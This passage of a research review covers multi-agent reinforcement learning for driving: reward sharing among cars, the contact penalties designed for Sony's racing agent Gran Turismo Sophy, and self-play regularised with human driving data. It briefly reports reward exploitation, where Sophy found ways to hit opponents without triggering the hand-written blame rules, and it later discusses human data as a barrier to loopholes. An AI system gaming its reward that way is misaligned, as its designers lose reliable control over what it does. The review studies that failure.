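| Car park, 10 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

CoPO did best in every scene, though its lead at the roundabout was smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was at the junction, where cars trained on private rewards rushed into the middle and blocked one another. When the researchers trained cars on the average reward of all cars present, none reached its destination in any scene, which the researchers attribute to the credit assignment problem.

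Greater concern for others does not fully explain the improvement at the junction, because about half of the improvement also appeared when the angles stayed scattered around zero and drivers gave others no weight on average. The paper doesn't list the angle among the inputs to CoPO's driving policy, so these random angles probably acted as noise in training rather than making some drivers patient and others pushy. It is unclear why such noise would help at the junction but do so much damage at the toll gates.

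Cars trained with CoPO yielded, queued and reversed to leave space, but they still competed by cutting in. In one recorded case, the car being cut off held its course and the two crashed. Peng and colleagues explain yielding partly by self-interest, since a crash would end the yielding car's own drive, so some yielding doesn't require a positive weight on other cars' rewards.

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. CoPO's cars gathered a little over 2,000 hours of driving, a tiny fraction of Gigaflow's. COIN also did better than CoPO at a 30-car junction in MetaDrive. But COIN's private-reward baseline did better than CoPO's too, so much of the difference between the two systems doesn't come from sharing rewards.

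### Later tests of sharing

Orłowski (2023), in *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving*, tested reward sharing among cars at simulated crossroads. Each car's reward was half its own result and half the average for all the cars. A version that used only the average did not learn successfully. Orłowski also included cars with no incentive to hurry in the comparison.

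| | Private, no reward for speed | Private, reward for speed | Half shared, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | 99.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| Hit another car | 0.32% | 2.73% | 2.16% |
| Average speed | 1.90 m/s | 2.57 m/s | 2.58 m/s |

Sharing rewards removed about a fifth of the collisions between cars without slowing traffic. But the reward for speed had made those collisions more than eight times as common, so the content of the private reward mattered much more than the sharing. When six cars share half their rewards, a crash that penalises two cars equally counts about 14 per cent more, relative to a driver's own speed, than under a private reward, so a modest effect is about what one would expect. Sharing raised the average speed only in scenes with more than about five cars.

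In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) first gave four cars a fully shared reward. With PPO, 62 per cent of test episodes had no collisions, but on average only about two of the four cars reached their destinations, because some cars had learned not to enter the junction. Reducing the reward for speed and enlarging the network raised the average number of arrivals to 3.08, and 58 per cent of episodes had no collisions.

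The researchers then replaced the fully shared reward with an equal mix of each car's own reward and the average reward, and trained the cars in stages of increasing difficulty. Collision-free episodes rose to 81 per cent and arrivals to 3.14. The staged training may have produced most of this improvement. A run with the same stages and a fully shared reward would have isolated the effect of the mixed reward.

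### Racing without ramming

In racing, by contrast, a driver has to beat its rivals without knocking their cars aside. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony trained a driver called Gran Turismo Sophy for a realistic PlayStation racing game.

The main reward was for progress along the track. With this reward alone, a driver behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, since overtaking risked a crash. The researchers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. If a is the driver's own progress, b is the progress of one nearby opponent and k is the weight on the bonus relative to progress, the two terms add up to

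a + k(a − b) = (1 + k)a − kb

The negative weight on the opponent's progress makes this a competitive social value orientation, with an angle of about −27 degrees if k is 1. Because the bonus is symmetrical, the driver can't gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car, the kind of loop the CoastRunners boat got stuck in.

Racing rules discourage dangerous contact but are vague, and human stewards judge each incident in context. The game reported when cars touched but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the search for a suitable penalty.

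The team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The driver sometimes became too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached. When the team made the penalty very large to demonstrate the effect, the driver pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

They then tried to penalise only the collisions their driver caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Under every version, the driver found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. About a week before its first public event, it was pushing cars aside and blocking so aggressively that testers expected the stewards to disqualify it.

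The final reward included a small penalty for any contact and larger penalties for clear misconduct. Hitting a car from behind incurred a penalty proportional to the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, another penalty applied to collisions that were probably the driver's fault. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the larger ones discouraged serious offences without making the driver overly cautious around other cars.

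Behaviour also depended on the opponents in training. Drivers that trained only against the game's built-in cars caused many collisions when they raced a well-trained opponent. Drivers that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and stopped being competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in cars and well-behaved trained ones produced the best results. A driver can therefore become timid because its penalty is too heavy or because it learned from its opponents that any close encounter ends in a crash.

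In July 2021, four copies of Sophy competed against a team of four leading human players in three races and lost 86–70. The researchers then enlarged the network, changed the training and improved the mix of opponents. In October, Sophy's team won 104–52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact in the final race, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

The contact penalties discouraged Sophy from winning in certain ways, much as a private crash penalty discourages a driver from pushing in at a merge, but none of them rewarded Sophy when an opponent did well. Sophy could therefore drive courteously even with a negative weight on every other driver's progress.

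### Designed or discovered?

One view of the merging and junction experiments is that designers build cooperation in when they choose a cooperative reward. Designers who set φ to 20 degrees have already decided that the gap in the first example is worth opening. In the motorway experiment, the learning cars also received a bonus for each successful merge. On this view, helping other drivers under such a reward is no more evidence of emergent cooperation than stopping at red lights to avoid a penalty.

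The opposing view is that the reward specifies which outcomes count, but the drivers still have to learn when and how to bring them about. In one motorway run, a learning car slowed and moved left to open a space for a merge, and the other learning cars sped up to help. After the merge, the first car moved back to the right because a human-driven car was blocking its lane. The designers didn't specify any of those moves. CoPO's drivers never reached their destinations when trained on the reward of the whole group, although that reward counted every driver's success. In the route-choice game of *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), the social term helped by making the best choices easier to learn.

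Orłowski relies less on altruism, arguing that cooperation is a natural strategy on difficult roads because a crash harms everyone involved equally. The crossroads results partly support this. Cars with private rewards and no incentive to hurry hit one another least, but adding a reward for speed undid much of that caution.

The view that cooperation is designed into the reward seems right about why a driver accepts a loss to itself. If its reward includes another car's gain, training will tend to reinforce actions that produce that gain, so the sacrifice follows from the reward design. A suitable weight does not guarantee cooperation, though, because the learning can still fail completely. In CoPO, nobody sets the weighting angle directly, but the designers still choose the global objective that determines it.

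The formula can be used to test what a driver has learned. If helping lowers a driver's own reward by 0.2, a driver at 20 degrees should help when the other car gains more than 0.55, and a driver at 40 degrees when the gain exceeds 0.24. Researchers can make the angle an input, as in the early roundabout test, and change it without retraining. If the threshold for helping shifts as predicted, the driver is responding to the size of the benefit. If the driver opens the gap regardless of how much the other car gains, it has probably learned a fixed habit of making room.

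### Too much yielding

At the narrow gap described earlier, the car that goes first gets 1 and the one that yields gets 0.6. Below 45 degrees, each driver does better by going first, provided the other yields. At 45 degrees, the order makes no difference to either driver. Above 45 degrees, each driver wants the other to go first, so they are in conflict again.

In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, two selfish drivers both yield in 84 per cent of meetings, compared with 90 per cent for two completely altruistic drivers. Altruistic drivers want to avoid a crash and get the other car through, but neither can do both without knowing what the other will do. A convention about who goes first would help them as much as it helps selfish drivers.

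Altruistic drivers are also easier to bluff. A selfish driver at the gap should yield once it thinks the chance that the other car will go is above 8.6 per cent. The threshold falls to 6.9 per cent at 45 degrees, because the driver also counts the other car's loss in a crash, and to 5.2 per cent at 90 degrees. A selfish driver could exploit this by edging forward even when it intends to stop. Sony AI had the same worry about its early, cautious racer, which human opponents might have learned to bully off the racing line.

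Exploitation doesn't always reduce the total reward. If a driver at 20 degrees lets in ten cars one after another, it loses 2 and they gain 10. The average reward rises, but the same driver takes the loss every time, and the cars that benefit never have to return the favour.

The routing experiments in Ingolstadt give a rough idea of how much considerate drivers lose among selfish ones. Psarou and colleagues gave a random tenth of the automated cars a reward that included a small weight on the delay they caused others. Random selection makes this a fairer comparison than the earlier one, in which the cars with the most influence on traffic received the social reward.

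| Automated cars with the social reward | Time saved by those cars | Time saved by the selfish automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.74% |
| A random 10% | 3.45% | 3.78% |
| All | 3.79% | – |

The considerate minority saved about a third of a percentage point less time than the selfish majority. Automated cars did slightly better when all of them were considerate than when all were selfish. This pattern fits a mild social dilemma, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The study didn't place a few randomly chosen selfish cars among considerate ones, which would have measured how much selfish cars gain by exploiting them.

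Raising the weight to 0.5, five times the value used in the table, improved human drivers' trips further, but the automated cars and traffic as a whole did worse. Designers could instead make the weight a driver gives others' rewards depend on how those others behave. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism with a preference for fairness in games that pose social dilemmas. In traffic, a similar preference might lead a driver to let one car in and then take its own turn. The driver would have to keep track of who had already given way, which a network without memory, like Gigaflow's, can't do.

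## Whether learned cooperation works with human drivers and other unfamiliar partners

A driving policy trained by self-play may do well in simulation because the other cars are copies of it and share its habits. On a real road, it would meet human drivers and other companies' automated cars, none of which trained with it.

### Two groups that pass on opposite sides

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a wide road with no markings, and each has to move to its own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each gets 1. If they choose differently, they crash and each gets −10. "Everyone keeps right" and "everyone keeps left" are equally good equilibria.

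Chance determines which side self-play settles on. If an untrained network happens to go right 55 per cent of the time, going right earns −3.95 on average against a copy and going left earns −5.05. Training makes going right more probable, which widens the difference, and eventually all the copies keep right. In another run that starts with a slight lean to the left, all the copies end up keeping left. Members of the same group score the maximum of 1 when they meet, but when a member of one group meets a member of the other, both get −10.

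Researchers measure this by cross-play. They train a policy several times from different random starting points, then test each policy with itself and with every other. The scores form a square table, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. If 20 runs split evenly between the two sides, the diagonal averages 1 because each policy matches itself. Each policy shares its convention with only 9 of the other 19, scoring 1 with those and −10 with the remaining 10, so the rest of the table averages (9 × 1 − 10 × 10) / 19, or about −4.8.

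In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten cars in a simple traffic game on a grid. Each car gained 1 for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A car moved to a group with the opposite convention earned less than it had in its original group.

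A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that policies will drive well among people. If every training run produces policies that drive much faster than a person would, they may work well with one another and still be unfit for human traffic.

Current simulators usually mark the direction of each lane, so drivers rarely have to work out which side of the road to use, but they still have to settle who goes first and how much distance to keep. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies of the same policy may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. The Tartu cars' order at junctions, which ignored stop lines, would also surprise a person.

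### Learning a convention from a few observations

The remedy that Lerer and Peysakhovich propose is to show the learner a little of how its future partners behave. During self-play, each car maximises its usual return plus a term for imitation,

λ × Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum covers observed pairs of a situation s and an action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough to make self-play settle on the side of the road that the group used. A network that only imitated those 20 observations drove badly. The observations didn't have to teach driving, because self-play did that. They only had to tip the choice between two equally good conventions.

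The same method can also lead agents to cooperate where self-play alone doesn't. In the researchers' version of the stag hunt, two agents on a grid can each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag at the same moment and get 5 each. Stepping on it alone earns nothing. Agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt together, and the researchers had to change the rewards to train a pair that did. Given a moderate number of observations of that pair, agents trained on the original rewards often learned to hunt together. Both agents gain from doing so, so this is coordination in which neither gives up reward to help the other.

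In all these games the observed partners were trained agents that followed one stable convention. Human drivers are less consistent.

### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried a similar idea on recorded human driving. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of it, taken from 200 Waymo scenes, and then trained cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator. This is a relative of the penalty that kept merging cars close to human driving. Training minimises

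(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × D(τ ‖ π)

where τ is the imitator, π is the policy being trained and D is the KL divergence between their action probabilities:

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log( τ(a) / π(a) )

The sum covers 651 combinations of acceleration and steering, and λ was 0.06 in the reported version. If the imitator waits 90 per cent of the time in a situation, a policy that does the same has a divergence of 0, while one that goes 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.76. Even a small weight is enough to break the tie between conventions that earn equal reward.

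Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal within eight seconds and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road. The table compares how the trained cars drove in the 200 training scenes among copies of themselves with how a single trained car drove among replayed recordings of human drivers.

| | Plain self-play | Human-regularised PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Among copies: reached goal | 93% | 93% |
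| Among copies: collided | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Among recorded drivers: reached goal | 73% | 84% |
| Among recorded drivers: collided | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The two reward curves looked much alike during training, so they did not show how differently the cars would perform with other partners. The penalty also cut the average distance between a car and the recorded driver's position by about 60 per cent. The imitator was a useful guide to human habits even though it drove poorly, reaching only about half of its goals.

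After watching 50 scenes, the researchers attributed the fall in collisions to the regularised cars' more human-like driving, which helped them fit in with the recorded drivers, and to the greater distance they kept from other vehicles. Only the first depends on a shared convention, since keeping extra distance is safer with almost any partner.

### A pinch of human data at larger scale

These cars are now mostly of historical interest, since a collision rate of 10 per cent is far too high and they had trained on only 140 million steps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, from June 2026, repeats the experiment with 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no terms for lanes, comfort or speed. The penalty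 for departing from the imitator has the same form as before, with a weight of 0.075.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle.

| | No human data | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among copies: collided | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Among recorded drivers: at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
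| Among recorded drivers: any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Among recorded drivers: left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Among recorded drivers: reached goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data did not reduce them further. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6 per cent. With 30 minutes of data, however, the share of fully successful drives barely changed because more cars left the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had seen the same increase in 2024 and attributed it to bad actions copied from the imitator. With ten minutes of data, the share of fully successful drives fell to 94.1 per cent.

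Adding human data to training changed the cars' pace most. Cars trained without it finished their drives in 38 steps on average, and cars trained with it took 64. Measured along the direction of travel, the first group was on average 13.3 metres from where the recorded driver had been, and the second 5.6 metres. The sideways errors were only 2.4 and 1.3 metres. Pure self-play had therefore produced cars that took roughly human routes but drove them very fast. They did so because the reward was discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, which made a goal worth 0.68 after 38 steps but only 0.53 after 64.

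In the researchers' videos, the cars with human data also kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded at junctions. They didn't count these behaviours, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from yielding and how much from going slower.

Training on more varied roads reduced at-fault collisions more than adding human data did. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, self-play alone gave an at-fault collision rate of 29.9 per cent after training on 100 scenes and 4.9 per cent after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the larger set lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent.

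### Anchoring to a larger model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger guide, a reference model that learned from Waymo's recordings to predict the next short movement of everyone in a scene. The model receives the whole scene, while each driver in training has only its own observation. It can therefore score separately, at every step, how human-like each driver's action was, which also eases credit assignment.

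SPACeR uses this judgement in two ways. It adds α log π_ref(a | s) to a driver's reward, where π_ref is the reference model, and it applies a divergence penalty of β × D(π ‖ π_ref). The penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Waymo's realism score. Drivers with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the log-probability term gave 0.69, and adding the penalty gave 0.73. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching goals did not lower the score.

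SPACeR's divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order from human-regularised PPO's, which affects what the penalty deters. Suppose people make some odd manoeuvre 0.1 per cent of the time and a trained driver makes it half the time. Human-regularised PPO's divergence, D(τ ‖ π), is then 0.69, because the driver still does the normal thing fairly often. SPACeR's, D(π ‖ τ), is 2.76, so at the same weight it more strongly deters behaviour that people hardly ever show.

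In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.716 for human-regularised PPO, 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Its driving network is about a fiftieth the size of that imitation model and runs about ten times as fast. The quality of the reference model mattered surprisingly little, as a tiny one that scored only 0.64 still produced drivers that scored 0.73. This fits the grid experiment, where a few observations could guide self-play but were too few to teach driving on their own.

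These figures can't be compared directly with the 2026 results. SPACeR trained for a twentieth as many steps. In its main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded human movements, so the drivers also learned from those. To avoid this, the 2026 study had the policy control every road user during training.

Realism scores are also a doubtful measure of how well simulated drivers would work with human ones. Chang and colleagues show a car losing points for legally driving straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. The score can also favour cars that reproduce sensor errors in the recordings. In the 2026 study, the imitation model trained on 52 days of data scored higher for realism than the self-play cars with 30 minutes of data (0.755 against 0.725), but had more than twice their rate of at-fault collisions.

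### Doing without human data

Simulated drivers trained without human data often do well among recorded human drivers, which weakens the case for using that data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported that Gigaflow beat earlier systems in this setting, and the pure self-play cars in the 2026 study completed 96.7 per cent of their drives in it.

Distelzweig and colleagues found less encouraging results. Their self-play policies caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Among rule-based cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high, and it did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. On 1,000 scenes chosen for their interactions, a self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 among copies of itself, 45 among the rule-based cars and 37 among recorded traffic.

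Not all of that drop comes from unfamiliar partners. In the same test, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model scored 21 among self-play cars and 15 among other cars controlled by that model. Its score fell by about the same proportion as the self-play policy's, although it had no training partners to overfit to. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for any car to drive in. The tenfold rise in collisions is better evidence of overfitting, but it needs the same comparison with the Intelligent Driver Model car. The self-play policy also did better than the two rule-based planners and the imitation model in seven of the eight kinds of traffic.

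These results may differ from Gigaflow's because its drivers met a greater variety of partners. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap, though this took an enormous amount of training. A driver that has met reckless, timid and inattentive partners can't rely on any one convention. Random weights alone aren't sufficient, since Sisask and colleagues also used them and their cars still got into stand-offs with scripted traffic.

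### What replayed drivers can test

Replayed traffic, which never reacts, is a fair test of whether a driver can anticipate ordinary human movements and leave enough room without help from others. Researchers can also replace only the other cars in a scene, so a rise in collisions must come from the new partners.

Replayed traffic can't test negotiation because the recorded cars don't react to the tested car. If a recorded driver slowed to let somebody in, the replayed car slows at that spot even when the tested car hangs back. If the tested car edges out where a person would have braked for it, the replayed car drives into it. A slow car can be hit from behind for the same reason. In the 2026 results, collisions that were not the tested car's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of human data, perhaps because the tested cars were slower and the replayed cars behind them couldn't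 brake.

Replay also cannot show that a driver helps anyone. Replayed cars follow their recorded trajectories whether the tested car makes room for them or holds them up, so the change in others' returns, ΔJ(others), is always zero unless there is a crash.

A driving policy can even specialise in traffic that never reacts. In the 2026 study, policies trained directly against recordings had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in the replay test, lower than any policy in the table, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when driving among copies of themselves. A ranking based on the replay test alone would favour them.

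Many recorded scenes require little interaction. In the 2024 study, more than 70 per cent of trajectories did not cross any other. Where paths did cross, cars trained by plain self-play collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent overall.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest three better tests: cross-play between separate training runs, cars that react, and people driving in virtual reality. The 2026 study used reactive cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. These are a limited substitute for people because they keep to their lanes and adjust only their speed. On the study's 200 hardest scenes, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, but the share of successful drives stayed at 89 per cent.

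### Cooperation, convention or barrier

Human data could improve a learned driver in at least three ways. It could make the driver more willing to help others, teach it the convention people follow, or keep it from exploiting loopholes or behaving in other ways that the reward fails to discourage.

The grid experiment shows that data can select a convention. The 2026 results on the hardest scenes partly fit this, since at-fault collisions fell by nearly half among recorded human drivers and by only about a quarter among rule-based cars, which don't share human habits. But human data also reduced collisions among copies, from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent. Copies already share a convention, so the data must have done more than select one.

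A study of transfer between cities supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate Boston drivers, then adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. The cars practised by self-play on Singapore's map, with a penalty for departing from the Boston model's behaviour and no recordings of Singapore drivers. The share of cars reaching their goals rose from 42 to over 90 per cent, and their realism score rose from 0.68 to about 0.77. The cars must have learned which side to drive on from the map, so whatever the Boston data contributed was more general. The researchers say they added the penalty partly to reduce reward exploitation.

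The hurried driving in the 2026 study is the best evidence that human data can act as a barrier to reward exploitation. The reward did not account for pace, so the cars rushed, and the human data slowed them down. The rushing came from a missing incentive more than a loophole, but a penalty for unusual behaviour should discourage both rushing and the exploitation of loopholes.

The evidence for cooperation is weaker. People do sometimes let others in even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and a driver that imitates them may do the same. In a hypothetical case, waiting lowers a driver's return by 0.05 and people wait 90 per cent of the time. Going 90 per cent of the time instead would gain the driver 0.04 on average but incur a penalty of 1.76λ, where λ is the weight on divergence from human behaviour. Waiting is therefore better once λ exceeds about 0.023, and both studies use larger weights.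 The driver would then accept a lower return, but only because people usually wait in similar scenes, whether or not waiting helps anybody on this occasion.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training otherwise identical drivers with and without human data, then putting both through three tests with partners that react to them. The table shows what human data should change under each explanation.

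| Test | Cooperation | Convention | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained drivers meet at a narrow gap | Little change | Far fewer crashes and stand-offs | Little change |
| A car is stuck in a side street, with no risk of a crash | Drivers stop more often as the benefit to it grows | Drivers stop as often as people do, whatever the benefit | Little change |
| A red-light line leaves room to drive round it | Little change | Little change | Detours become rare |

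The drivers would need to travel at similar speeds, since slower cars might do better at the gap for reasons unrelated to convention. Researchers could slow the group trained without human data by discounting its rewards less steeply.

They could also train one group on 30 minutes of driving in which the person met no other traffic, and another on 30 minutes full of merges and junctions. The empty-road recordings would contain human speeds and lane-keeping but no yielding. If training on them prevented as many collisions as training on the busy ones, neither courtesy nor a rule about who goes first could explain the benefit. Human data made the average drive in the 2026 study about two thirds longer, so the empty-road recordings might well account for much of that benefit.
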